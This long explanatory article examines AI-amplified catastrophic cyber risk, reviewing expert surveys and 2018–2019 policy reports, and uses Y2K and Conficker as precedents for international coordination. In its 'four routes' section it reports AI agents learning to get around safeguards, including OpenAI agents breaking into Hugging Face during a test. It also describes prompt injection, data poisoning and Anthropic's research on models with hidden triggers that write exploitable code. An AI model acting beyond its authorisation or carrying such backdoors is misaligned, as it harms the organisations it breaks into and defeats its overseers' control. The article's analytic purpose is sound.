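# Global catastrophic cyber risks from AI and early international coordination to prevent them

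## What a global catastrophic cyber risk is, and how AI could add to it

A global catastrophic cyber risk is the chance that a failure or attack in computer systems causes losses in many countries on the scale of a million deaths or 100 billion US dollars. No known cyberattack has killed people on anything like that scale, and the NotPetya attack of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in losses, about a tenth of the financial figure. The risk is a concern because software now runs most critical infrastructure (the systems whose loss endangers life or the economy, such as power, water, hospitals and payments), and organisations in many countries often buy that software from the same suppliers.

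Artificial intelligence could add to this risk in two ways. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can write and debug software, so they can also help someone find and exploit its flaws. Developers increasingly run these models as AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Hospitals, banks and grid operators are also building these models into their work, which adds another component that can fail or be attacked.

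A disaster of this kind would cross borders, and no government or company could prevent it alone. Early coordination means the agreements or working routines that states, companies or civil society set up before the first such disaster. It is hard, partly because no such disaster has happened yet and people disagree about how likely one is.

### Where the threshold comes from

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a million deaths or $100 billion as markers of "catastrophic" harm. The study asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them. For each risk within their own field, the experts spread 100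 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this once assuming no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

Without new safeguards, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For "weapons and cyberattacks" it was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), just behind "dangerous capabilities" at 21.5%. With pragmatic measures, the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%. Experts also placed this risk among their top three concerns more often than any other, though only 26.8% of them did so.

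These numbers are startling, but there are good reasons to treat them with caution. The survey groups cyberattacks with chemical, biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so it has no figure for cyberattacks alone. Some experts may have been thinking of an engineered pathogen and others of the power grid, but their answers went into the same average. The severity scale also covered ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms, and a respondent could choose "catastrophic" because of any one of them.

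The money threshold also caused problems. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because cybercrime already costs more than that each year. Even then, one panellist wrote of a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, apparently dividing the $100 billion threshold by five, and argued that attacks involving AI had already passed it. On that reading, ordinary crimes can add up to a catastrophe. The definition at the start of this section is narrower. It covers only a failure or attack whose own consequences reach the threshold across many countries, and the survey's percentages do not directly measure that risk.

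The survey's panel consisted of specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and some had put themselves forward. Only 84 of the 272 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. Earlier forecasting tournaments gave chances of AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but at least one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths, which makes the comparison nearly useless. Saeri and colleagues report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, a margin wide enough to allow about 2% where the panel said 21%. They also warn against combining the 18 risks into one large probability, since the catastrophes probably overlap. The survey is decent evidence that informed people rank this risk near the top, but it gives only weak support for any particular percentage.

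In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) defines catastrophe more narrowly, as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and notes that people do not usually regard cyber risks as catastrophic. An attack that froze payments on several continents could plausibly cost $100 billion while killing few people, so it would meet the earlier definition but perhaps not Chin's.

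### From a flaw to a disaster

A cyberattack has to get through several stages before it does harm on this scale, and AI could change each of them. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by Australia's national science agency of 226 sources, describes similar stages for critical infrastructure: new capability, entry, spread, loss of control and weak response. It adds that real incidents need not follow that order.

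A cyberattack usually begins with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. The maker fixes the flaw with a software update called a patch. A flaw that has no patch yet is called a zero-day. AI can speed up the search for such flaws. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), which summarises a July 2025 roundtable of about fifty experts, gives the example of Big Sleep, a Google system that found a flaw human auditors had missed. Google patched it. An attacker could run the same kind of search, so the risk depends largely on whether defenders or attackers find a flaw first and on how quickly owners install the patch, which often takes them a long time.

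Next, the attacker needs an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of the vulnerability. Thapa and colleagues find that language models reduce the skill needed at stages from scouting the target to adapting malicious code. The attacker must still gain access, check that the exploit works, and decide what to do with it. Experts at the 2025 roundtable saw less cause for concern, describing attackers' use of AI as "incremental, not transformative". Their judgement predates the frontier models of 2026. It also rested largely on motive, because criminals who earn well from stolen passwords and known flaws have little reason to change their methods. That reasoning doesn't apply to a state that wants to disable a rival's grid.

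A cyberattack can spread from one victim to thousands. A worm copies itself from machine to machine without human help, while a supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they trust. The Morris worm of 1988 got into thousands of computers with fixed instructions and no ability to learn. Malware containing an AI agent could in principle probe a network and change its approach when blocked, a possibility that the Federation of American Scientists labels as speculation about future models. It is not well understood how far failures involving AI would spread between sectors, such as from telecommunications to power. Only 23 of the sources in the Australian review address this kind of spread, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence, and the review describes the evidence as sparse.

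Code can break machinery. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, 30 lines of code shook a 27-ton diesel generator to pieces. The Stuxnet worm, which Chin takes as a precedent for AI-assisted attacks, reportedly put about 1,000 centrifuges out of use at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. But to cause physical damage, an attacker has to understand the target plant's control protocols, safety limits and site-specific engineering. AI can shorten the time needed to learn these, but according to Thapa and colleagues it does not remove the barrier.

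Whether a large outage becomes a catastrophe depends heavily on how long it lasts, and therefore on how quickly systems recover. The Australian review describes a hypothetical case in which a grid operator uses an AI assistant that reads manuals, incident tickets and notes on the network. An attacker tampers with one of those sources. During a disturbance, the assistant recommends a switching step that looks routine but is unsafe. A staff member short of time accepts it, which puts neighbouring systems under strain. Other tools draw on the same false information. Recovery then stalls because the staff have no plan for this kind of failure and it is unclear whether the vendor or the grid operator should act. The review does not measure how often this might happen, but each step is fairly ordinary.

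AI can also help defenders at this stage by sorting alerts and summarising incidents. But defenders have to prove that a tool is safe before they use it on a power station's systems, while attackers can try one without that proof.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* uses a formula from national security planning, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, and argues that AI may raise all three terms by making attackers more capable, making systems more opaque and leaving less time to respond. Because the terms multiply, raising each by half would make the risk about 3.4 times as large (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). Likewise, a defender who halves the consequence halves the risk, even if attackers stay as capable as before. Nobody can measure the terms this precisely, so the formula is only an aid to reasoning.

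### A thousand hospitals with one flaw

Most computer failures are local, and society absorbs them. Common-mode failure is different: many systems fail simultaneously because they share one flaw or supplier.

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each face a 1% chance per year of a serious computer outage, and that the outages are unrelated. About 10 hospitals then have an outage each year, and their patients can go to another hospital nearby. The number might be 5 in some years and 16 in others, but 100 in one year is practically impossible, with a probability below 1 in 10^60.

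Suppose all 1,000 hospitals run the same software, with one flaw that has a 1% chance of being exploited each year. In 99 years out of 100, no hospital fails. In the remaining year they all fail, and patients can't be sent to another hospital. The average is still 10 failures a year, the same as if each hospital had a separate 1% risk, so a manager who looks only at the average, or only at her own hospital's risk, sees no difference.

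An arrangement in between is to divide the hospitals equally among four suppliers, each with its own independent 1% flaw.

| Arrangement | Average outages per year | Chance of 250 or more in a year | Chance that all 1,000 fail in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 10 | practically zero | practically zero |
| Four suppliers | 10 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One shared flaw | 10 | 1% | 1% |

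With four suppliers instead of one, large failures happen about four times as often, but each leaves three quarters of the hospitals working. This benefit disappears if the four products contain the same third-party component, which buyers often cannot check. An advantage of having a single supplier is that one patch can protect every hospital if it arrives in time.

AI could raise the 1% yearly chance of total failure by speeding up the discovery of flaws. At 3%, such a failure would happen every 33 years on average instead of every 100. AI models can also become the shared component themselves. For example, two hospitals with different suppliers may unknowingly rely on the same AI company. The Federation of American Scientists describes a growing "IT monoculture" in which many products depend on a handful of models, and suggests that governments encourage the use of several vendors and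 the ability to swap one model for another. Thapa and colleagues describe a similar dependence on shared software libraries and update channels.

### Four routes to catastrophe

Misuse by states or criminals is the route most people have in mind. Both have some reason to stop short of catastrophe, because criminals usually need their victims to remain able to pay and states have to consider retaliation. But their tools may spread further than they intend. According to the Federation's account, WannaCry and NotPetya, the two large worms of 2017, potentially spread much further than their makers intended.

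An AI agent could also cause the harm by acting beyond its authorisation, without anyone planning an attack. Developers train agents to complete tasks, and an agent may learn to get around safeguards that block it. In July 2025 the experts at the Federation's roundtable knew of this only from controlled experiments; break-ins at real organisations came to light a year later. Some existing classifications fit such cases badly. Chin classes cyber offence as intentional and describes a direct path from a capable model to an attack and its damage. Saeri and colleagues' "dangerous capabilities" category is broader, covering harm by misuse, by accident or by a system whose goals conflict with those of its users.

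Attackers can also target AI systems that others depend on. They can hide instructions in text that a model will read (prompt injection) or slip false examples into its training data. A model can also carry a hidden trigger. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained models to behave normally until a certain cue appeared and then write exploitable flaws into code. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior and made it harder to detect. An attacker who corrupted a widely used model in this way could reach many users without breaking into each one's systems separately.

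Finally, a state could misread an intrusion as an act of war. Establishing who carried out a cyberattack, known as attribution, is slow, and a government that finds an intruder in its military networks may not know whether the purpose is espionage or preparation for a strike. The gravest case involves nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists argues that an intrusion into early-warning or launch systems could lead to a catastrophic miscalculation, and it recalls past false alarms, some of which began when someone mistakenly fed a training scenario into live equipment. Faster and more autonomous attacks would leave governments less time to work out what was happening. The evidence for this route is thin, consisting of a few sentences of reasoning by analogy. It still deserves attention because the deaths would come from the war, so even a trivial intrusion could lead to catastrophe.

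### When safety depends on the least careful party

An agreement on precautions can prevent some of these dangers only if every party keeps it. Suppose that 20 companies and states each hold an AI model able to break into well-defended systems, and all promise to keep it from criminals. If each has a 95% chance of keeping the promise, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 keep it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. For a 95% chance that all 20 keep it, each would have to be about 99.7% reliable.

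The arithmetic assumes that a single lapse is enough to do the damage. That is nearly true for a stolen model, which thieves can copy and use without the developer's safeguards. It is much less true of patching, because a hospital that installs the update removes that flaw from its own machines whatever its neighbours do. The arithmetic also assumes that the parties behave independently. A common inspector or law could make them reliable together, so correlation would help here, although it is dangerous among the hospitals. In the extreme case, where all comply or none do, the 36% rises to 95%.

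Incentives discourage developers from taking precautions. A developer that holds back a capable model or spends heavily on guarding it bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to others. Saeri and colleagues treat this as a collective-action problem, in which each party does better by leaving the effort to others. Their panel put the chance of catastrophe from competition between AI developers or states at 16.6%. They also observe that most current legislation applies only within individual countries, so the least careful party may well be beyond the reach of the others' laws.

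## The 2019 Newman report and other early calls for coordination

Researchers were calling for coordination on AI security years before AI agents broke into real organisations. In February 2019 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Toward AI Security: Global Aspirations for a More Resilient Future*, by Jessica Cussins Newman. This account of its contents relies on a description, *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*, in Digital Watch's online guide to digital policy. The description omits the author and date, which come from Kavanagh's notes in *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges* (2019).

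Newman examined the robustness and resilience of AI systems from a cybersecurity standpoint. Broadly, a robust system keeps working when someone tampers with it, and a resilient one recovers after it fails. She set out a framework for AI security and analysed the AI strategies and policies of ten countries. She found significant policy gaps, but also opportunities for coordination and cooperation among all ten.

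Those openings matter because governments can adjust their plans to one another fairly easily while they are still drafting them, but it gets harder once agencies, budgets and contracts are in place. Using an opening is harder than identifying one, because it takes money and staff and may mean giving up an advantage.

Three other works from 2018 and 2019 show what people could foresee at the time. They disagree about whether AI is mainly a weapon, a target or a source of rivalry between states, and therefore about who should act.

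### AI as a weapon and as a target

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examined the use of AI as a weapon. Its 26 authors came from universities, AI companies and civil society, and their work grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and sorted the threats into three domains: digital security (such as automated hacking), physical security (such as attacks with drones or hijacked vehicles) and political security (such as mass surveillance and fabricated video).

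Their central argument is that AI could save attackers labour. An attacker usually has to choose between reaching many victims and fooling each one well. A crude fraudulent email is easy to send to a million people, but few fall for it. A message that imitates a colleague works much better, but someone has to research the target and write it. If AI does that work, an attacker can send convincing messages to many people, including those who were previously not worth the trouble.

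The same reasoning applies to finding vulnerabilities. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues expected AI to speed up both the discovery of flaws and the writing of exploits, although they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had held a contest for programs that attack other systems while defending themselves, but the winner then did poorly against human experts.

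In one of their fictional scenarios, large companies use automated search to secure their systems, and criminal groups adopt the same methods a year or two later. The criminals build ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and keep adding new exploits to it. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each. Twenty million payments would come to €6 billion, well short of the $100 billion threshold for a global catastrophe, although that total excludes lost work and ruined equipment. The outbreak ends when software makers use uninfected machines to break into infected ones and remove the malware, but this wrecks millions more devices and disrupts heating and lighting systems around the world.

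By 2026 the prediction about finding flaws had come true, as Google's Big Sleep shows. The predicted timing looks less accurate. The five-year window closed in early 2023, but in July 2025 the experts at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable still described attackers' use of AI as incremental. Brundage and colleagues had warned, however, that some of their scenarios might not happen within five years, or at all.

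They missed more because of the scope they chose. They considered only deliberate harm and left accidents to the separate field of AI safety. They also set aside races in which competing groups neglect safety, though they called that threat real and urgent. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being directed to by a malicious user.

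*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, distinguished two kinds of attack on AI systems. In an input attack, the attacker alters what the system perceives. For example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car read it as a green light. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the system's training data or learning process so that it later fails in a way the attacker chose.

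Comiter worried most that nobody could patch these weaknesses. Ordinary vulnerabilities are usually programmers' mistakes, which are hard to find but easy to correct. He thought the weakness in AI systems was well known but had no known remedy. It came from the way the systems learn patterns from data, so even a carefully built model would have it. He also argued that technical difficulty would not keep most people from carrying out such attacks. The methods behind deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people, were at least as advanced, and amateurs used them widely once someone had put them into a simple app.

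Comiter's analysis has held up well, even though the technology has changed. He wrote mostly about image classifiers, but prompt injection is an input attack in his sense, and the hidden triggers that Anthropic's researchers planted in models resemble his poisoning attacks. The persistence of those triggers after safety training fits his view that the problem is fundamental, but doesn't prove that it can't be fixed. He paid much less attention to AI that attacks other computer systems by itself. He wrote that AI at the time possessed "no knowledge, no thought, and no intelligence", and the attackers he described were always people.

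Comiter also saw the danger of a shared supplier, but noted that a specialist supplier can afford better protection than companies that each build their own AI, because those companies cannot easily pool money and expertise for defence. Splitting a market among more suppliers could therefore leave each of them easier to attack.

### Who was supposed to act

Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take the harmful uses of their work seriously and warn those affected when they foresee one. Both groups should borrow good practice from fields with more experience, such as computer security, where "red teams" attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. More kinds of people should also join the discussion, including civil society and national security experts.

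These recommendations are sensible but modest, and none requires two governments to agree on anything. Some of the questions left for future research were more ambitious. One was whether researchers should share certain offensive methods only among trusted organisations, which could use them to find flaws. The authors did not expect secrecy to work for long, because well-funded attackers can steal code. Such sharing is close to what AI developers in 2026 call staged access, where defenders or vetted users get a capable model first and everyone else gets it later, if at all.

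Comiter proposed a more definite plan, called "AI Security Compliance" and modelled on the security rules for companies that handle card payments. Before adopting an AI system, an organisation would ask what value it adds, how easily someone could attack it, how much damage an attack would do, what the organisation would lose by not using it, and whether another method would work instead. The organisation could decide to use the system only partially, under human supervision. It would then protect its data and models and plan its response to successful attacks. Regulators would require compliance for government systems and for private uses where an attack could endanger the public.

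All of this was policy for the United States, and Comiter's proposal that the country develop attacks on its rivals' AI systems conflicts with international cooperation. A government that keeps an ordinary flaw secret to use as a weapon also leaves its own citizens exposed. This is a strong reason for coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first, so that a patch exists before the flaw becomes public. Comiter argued that secrecy does less harm when no patch is possible, because a rival can exploit the weakness whatever the United States does. He made an exception for attacks that a rival probably couldn't devise alone, since these might leak.

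If Comiter is right, disclosing vulnerabilities, one of the main forms of cooperation in computer security, works poorly for AI. But disclosure has other uses. A hospital that learns its AI model can be manipulated can put a person in charge of the decision or stop using the model for dangerous tasks. People also need that kind of information to answer Comiter's own questions for adopters.

Kavanagh was more concerned with states. She had worked for a United Nations expert group on conduct in cyberspace, and her paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, covered AI, information technology, biotechnology and space. Because the effects of these technologies cross borders, she thought uncoordinated national rules would probably not work. She expected rivalry among the leading powers to fragment and delay regulation. She also blamed weaknesses in software and supply chains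 on a business model in which companies release products first and fix the problems later.

Kavanagh was also cautious about voluntary schemes. Scores of governments, companies and civil society groups had joined the Paris Call, France's declaration on security in cyberspace, but she doubted that good intentions were enough. She cited Volkswagen's emissions scandal, which she thought showed the weakness of a voluntary scheme with conflicts of interest in its design and oversight.

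Newman's most specific warning was about crises. States were responding to one another's cyber operations with their own, and she thought this could escalate. She described real diplomatic channels between the main powers as largely nonexistent, and existing arrangements for managing a crisis would probably fail without them. She urged governments to put money and political effort into these channels.

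Kavanagh's expectations look sound in 2026, though some were so broad that they could hardly have been wrong. Most legislation still applies only within national borders, as Saeri and colleagues observed. The United States and China did not announce a channel for AI incidents until late 2026, seven years after her paper. The evidence on companies is more mixed. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a rule that covered only finished products would have applied too late.

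### The case for acting early

None of these works makes the whole argument for early coordination, but together they cover most of it. The argument is that early on, fewer parties have to agree, their interests are not yet fixed, they can practise before a crisis, and engineers can still build safeguards into products.

The number of parties matters because AI spreads quickly. Brundage and colleagues noted that others often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. Five parties form 10 pairs that might need an understanding with each other, and twenty form 190. The chance that all parties keep their promises also falls, from about 77% for five parties to the 36% calculated earlier for twenty.

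But an agreement among five does not bind the fifteen who come later, and they may resent rules they had no part in writing. Kavanagh saw signs of this in 2019, when most of the new declarations of AI principles came from rich Western countries. She feared a split that would be hard to mend unless others joined in. Including more parties slows agreement but makes it more likely that the group includes whoever turns out to matter.

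Agreement should also be easier while nobody knows who will gain from a technology, because a government that could end up ahead or behind has reason to accept a rule that is fair to both. A government that already has a lead will see the same rule as a sacrifice. For AI, this opportunity may already have been closing. Kavanagh pointed out that the leaders of China, Russia and the United States had all publicly presented AI as a matter of national power, and that few powerful states had been willing to restrain themselves. Comiter expected companies to resist as well, by calling the rules a burden or denying that their products were risky.

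Rehearsing the response to an attack is the least controversial part of these proposals. After the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, Facebook's software automatically removed 1.2 million of the 1.5 million known uploads of the attack video, and the company had to use other techniques for the rest. Comiter took this as a reason to have a second method ready before the first one fails. He also wanted organisations to keep maps of which AI systems share data or models, so that staff who discover one compromised system know at once which others to check. A company can rehearse all this by itself, but governments that distrust each other would find it harder to do together, because an honest exercise may reveal their weaknesses.

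The argument about products starts from unequal protection. Big companies and governments can pay for their own defences, but Brundage and colleagues worried about small businesses, poorer states and individuals, who mostly rely on whatever comes with the products they use. An email provider's spam filter, for example, protects millions of people without any effort on their part. Not every safeguard will arrive this way, because the people harmed by an insecure product often can't improve it. Brundage and colleagues therefore thought coordinated regulation might be necessary.

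Comiter also pointed out that companies had connected infrastructure to the internet much faster than they secured it, and that cyberattacks had then cost billions of dollars. He admitted that better planning might not have prevented all of this, but was certain that prevention would have been easier than repair. This was an informed judgement, since he did not compare the costs of the two. His argument is most persuasive for the AI weaknesses he described, because nobody can count on a later patch to remove them.

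### When early rules aim at the wrong danger

Even if all four claims are true, people who act early need to know roughly which threats they face, and the record so far gives reason to doubt that they will. Rules based only on the threats in the 2018 study would have concentrated on malicious users and neglected accidents. Attention is also limited, and Kavanagh worried that the debate about autonomous weapons, though important, would crowd out other questions about AI and national security.

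Poorly targeted rules can do harm. Brundage and colleagues mentioned two American laws, one on computer misuse and one on copyright, that critics say expose security researchers to legal risk. Systems become less secure if researchers stop looking for flaws because they fear prosecution, and rules on AI could have similar effects. Comiter acknowledged that his advice to keep data and models private would make it harder for outsiders to check whether a system is fair, and suggested trusted auditors as a compromise. He also thought the field was changing too fast for regulators to cover every use of AI.

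Two people who agree about how likely a danger is can still reasonably disagree about whether to act on it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit to build in now and 10 units to add later, and let *p* be the chance that the danger it addresses turns out to be real. Waiting costs 10*p* on average, so acting now is better if *p* is above 10%. If the safeguard also does 5 units of harm when the danger is not real, the expected loss from acting now is 1 + 5(1 − *p*), and *p* has to be above 40% to justify it. If waiting also means suffering 10 units of damage before the safeguard is in place, the threshold drops to 24%.

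Brundage and colleagues accepted much of the objection. They warned policymakers not to obstruct research without a matching benefit, and asked whether security reviews before publication would be premature. They disagreed among themselves on many points but held that uncertainty should not prevent precautions. One precedent they cited was a 1968 NATO conference in Garmisch, where experts agreed that unreliable software was a growing risk and outlined practices that are now common. Another was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists promoted a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) and began researching ways to contain the organisms.

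The Garmisch and Asilomar conferences are encouraging precedents, but both are successes picked by people arguing for early action, so they are weak evidence of how often such efforts fail. Garmisch was also not especially early, since software projects were already running late and over budget. Asilomar is the closer parallel, but no group of AI researchers can pause the work of every company and government the way the researchers there could pause their own experiments.

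A better reply is to begin with measures that help against several dangers. Tested backups, a current list of contacts and a rehearsed plan for shutting down a compromised system are useful whether the cause is a criminal, a foreign state or a fault in an AI agent. In terms of the calculation above, such measures do little harm if one particular danger never appears, and the chance that at least one appears is higher than the chance of any single one. Narrow bans and detailed technical standards need better evidence because they help only if the people who write them predict the danger correctly. A 2018 law against malicious use of AI would probably have done nothing to stop OpenAI's agents from entering Hugging Face, but a rehearsed way for the two companies to contact each other could have helped whatever the cause.

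## The Year 2000 problem and the Conficker worm: coordination before and during a shared failure

After the Morris worm spread in November 1988, DARPA paid for the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, to give computer experts a standing place to call in an emergency. Many governments and companies later set up their own teams. Two much larger cooperative efforts followed. In 1999 nearly every government prepared for the Year 2000 problem (Y2K), a flaw in the way computers stored dates. In 2009 a group of volunteers tried to contain Conficker, a worm that had already infected millions of computers. Unlike the date flaw, Conficker had an author, who changed the worm in response to what the defenders did.

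### A flaw with a known date

In the 1960s, computer storage was expensive, so programmers saved space by writing years with two digits, such as 65 for 1965. The habit lasted because few of them expected their programs to still be in use at the end of the century. Arithmetic on these dates worked through 1999. In 2000, a program would calculate the age of a person born in 1965 as 00 − 65 = −65, and a card that expired in 2001 would seem to have expired in 1901. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes a 104-year-old American who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because a computer had stored her birth year as 88.

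Martyn Thomas had led Y2K consulting at the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche. He had a professional stake in the problem, but he had also seen far more affected systems than most of its critics. He thought the flaw differed from ordinary software errors because it risked a common-mode failure, like that of the thousand hospitals, though the systems shared a programming habit rather than a supplier.

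Some companies tested their systems in advance. Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. Kraft tested 832 controllers in its food factories and found that about 83 used dates. Only about three of those (4%) had a fault, but Kraft would have had to stop a production line if one of them failed. A related mistake had already shut an aluminium plant on the last day of 1996, a leap year, when its control software subtracted 366 from 366 and couldn't handle the zero. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the failure in time to take over by hand, saving millions of dollars.

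The Year 2000 problem was unusual because it had a known deadline. *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the Australian Treasury's observation that most economic disturbances come without a known date, while this one gave firms time to make other plans. Nobody could postpone the date, and everyone would soon find out whose preparations had worked.

Some failures were bound to come before 1 January 2000, though, because many programs process future dates and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. The consultancy Gartner expected about 35% of failures in 1999. The economist Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, used that estimate to argue against the pessimists. If a third of the failures were due in 1999 and no critical system had failed, he reasoned, people should have lowered their forecasts of January failures well before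 the new year.

### The cooperation centre and the night of the change

The World Bank began an international programme on the Year 2000 problem in 1997. In December 1998, it and the United Nations brought together officials from more than 120 countries, who wanted a central body to connect their efforts. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in Washington in February 1999, with the backing of a UN working group and money from the World Bank. Several governments contributed staff or services, and an international alliance of technology companies also helped.

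The International Y2K Cooperation Center was never an official arm of the UN or the World Bank, according to its final report (2000). It could deal with governments in their name without the delays of formal status, but it could not force anyone to make repairs. It mainly passed information among national coordinators, the officials in charge of Y2K in more than 170 countries. It sent a bulletin to some 400 people about every ten days, and it counted 45 regional conferences while it operated. Coordinators exchanged advice on how to set up a national office, test systems and prepare for a breakdown. Rich countries gave more than $100 million in direct aid to poorer ones, and the World Bank lent another $169 million.

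An arrangement like this depends on honest reports, and governments had an obvious reason to claim that they were ready. Outside forecasters discounted what the coordinators told them, but the centre later found that the coordinators had nearly always predicted better than the outsiders. It attributed this to the deadline, because an official who promised too much in November would have to answer for it in January. The centre was judging its own members, but its explanation is plausible. This check would not work for a danger with no date, since a false assurance might go unnoticed for years.

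For the night of the rollover, the centre set up a Global Status Watch, in which 159 countries reported the state of their systems before and after midnight. The coordinators used a standard form to make the reports comparable. New Zealand would be the first industrialised country to enter the new year, 13 hours ahead of Greenwich. According to *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000*, the planners hoped that any failure there would give other countries time to react. The large economies, the UN's emergency coordinator, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund stood by to help any country that could not cope alone, and Government Executive (1999) mentions plans to coordinate donations of food and clothing.

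The United States and Russia made a separate arrangement for nuclear weapons because they feared that faulty dates might produce a false alarm in an early-warning system. From 30 December to 15 January, their officers sat together at an air force base in Colorado, where each side could assure the other that it had not launched an attack. Relations between the two countries were poor at the time. Bosch, who had independently reviewed the centre's report, points out in *The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation on Information Infrastructure Security* (2017) that countries cooperated on Y2K despite the conflicts in Kosovo and Kashmir.

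The centre recorded no serious disruption of critical services anywhere. Some credit-card systems and cash machines failed and, according to an article in the Gulf Times, 15 nuclear reactors shut down. The centre planned to close on 1 March 2000, and the network of coordinators broke up when it closed.

### Did the preparations prevent a disaster?

The night may have passed quietly because the repairs worked, or because there had never been much to repair. Quiggin, who had argued the second view in print before the event, thought that most of the money was wasted. His best evidence came from countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. Eastern Europe had more pressing concerns and almost entirely ignored the problem. A British task force warned travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany around the new year.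 Yet these countries had no more trouble than Australia, which had spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. Unprepared schools and small businesses also did fine. Quiggin concluded that for most systems it would have been enough to wait and repair whatever broke.

He blamed the overspending on incentives. An official who recommended waiting would get little credit for the savings if all went well and heavy blame if something failed, while one who recommended checking everything ran almost no risk, because a quiet New Year would look like proof that the checks had worked.

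Defenders reply that the countries that started late benefited from other people's work. In 1996, repairing a large business program was expected to cost $1 to $2 per line of code. By 1999, automatic tools had cut this to a few cents, so the cost for a program of 500,000 lines fell from at least $500,000 to perhaps $15,000. Engineers had also learned by then that only a few kinds of embedded equipment posed a serious risk, so a country that started late could skip most of the inspections. An article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth says South Korea and Russia seemed to get away with doing little, but objects that critics forget the software patches. A company that had repaired a product for its American customers could send the same patch to customers in South Korea.

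Quiggin gave two answers to this argument. If copied repairs were enough, checking vast numbers of devices one by one can't also have been vital. And if Italy's method worked, Australia should have used it too. He also rejected the idea that Italy had escaped because it had fewer computers, arguing that a country that relied on older machines should have had more of the flaw.

Quiggin's first answer is good, and it counts against much of the checking. His second is weaker, because if every country had waited for repairs from abroad, there would have been none to copy. Italy is also a poor test of doing nothing, because it did work on its critical systems, which Quiggin himself would have exempted from waiting. The centre drew a similar lesson in its final report, where it praised the decision to deal with critical infrastructure first and leave minor faults for later.

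The count of failures is not fully reliable. Japan required institutions even in its most remote regions to report any glitch that might be related to the date. When Japan's coordinator asked what other countries had done, the centre's director replied that most had probably passed on only the serious glitches, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *IYCC Conference Call*. Small faults in countries that spent little may therefore have gone unrecorded, but a national blackout would not have, and nobody reported one.

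The centre put private spending at $200 billion worldwide, and Quiggin cites estimates of up to $500 billion for the total cost. Both figures exceed the $100 billion threshold for a global catastrophe, the kind of disaster the precautions were meant to prevent. Spending $200 billion makes sense to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing $1 trillion, for example, but not to avoid a few days of wrong invoices. Some of the spending had other benefits, because many organisations made their first full list of their own systems and suppliers.

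This evidence doesn't show how much the centre contributed. It opened less than eleven months before the deadline, when the largest companies had been at work for years, and claimed only to have made other people's work more efficient. Many organisations never took part in the exchange. Anderson (1999) complained in *The Millennium Bug*, three weeks before the deadline, that they had spent fortunes on the problem and refused to share their findings. The centre is good evidence that almost all governments can exchange technical information quickly when it suits them. It is much weaker evidence that such exchanges prevent catastrophes, because there may have been no catastrophe to prevent.

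### Conficker and its daily list of names

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft issued an urgent patch for a flaw in Windows that a worm could use. Conficker appeared four weeks later and spread through computers whose owners had not installed the patch. One security company estimated that 30% of Windows machines still lacked it in January 2009. The worm got into the British defence ministry and the French and German armed forces. One researcher put the peak at 15 million machines, which others thought too high, and a year after the outbreak estimates still ranged from 5 to 13 million, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security.

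The infected machines formed a botnet, a large group of computers that one person can control remotely. Older botnets contacted a few fixed internet addresses for instructions, and defenders learned to block them. Conficker instead used the date to calculate a new list of 250 meaningless domain names every day, and each infected machine tried the names on the list. The worm's author could run the same calculation, register any one of the names for a few dollars and put new instructions there. The worm accepted only instructions with the author's cryptographic signature, so nobody else could take over the botnet just by registering a name.

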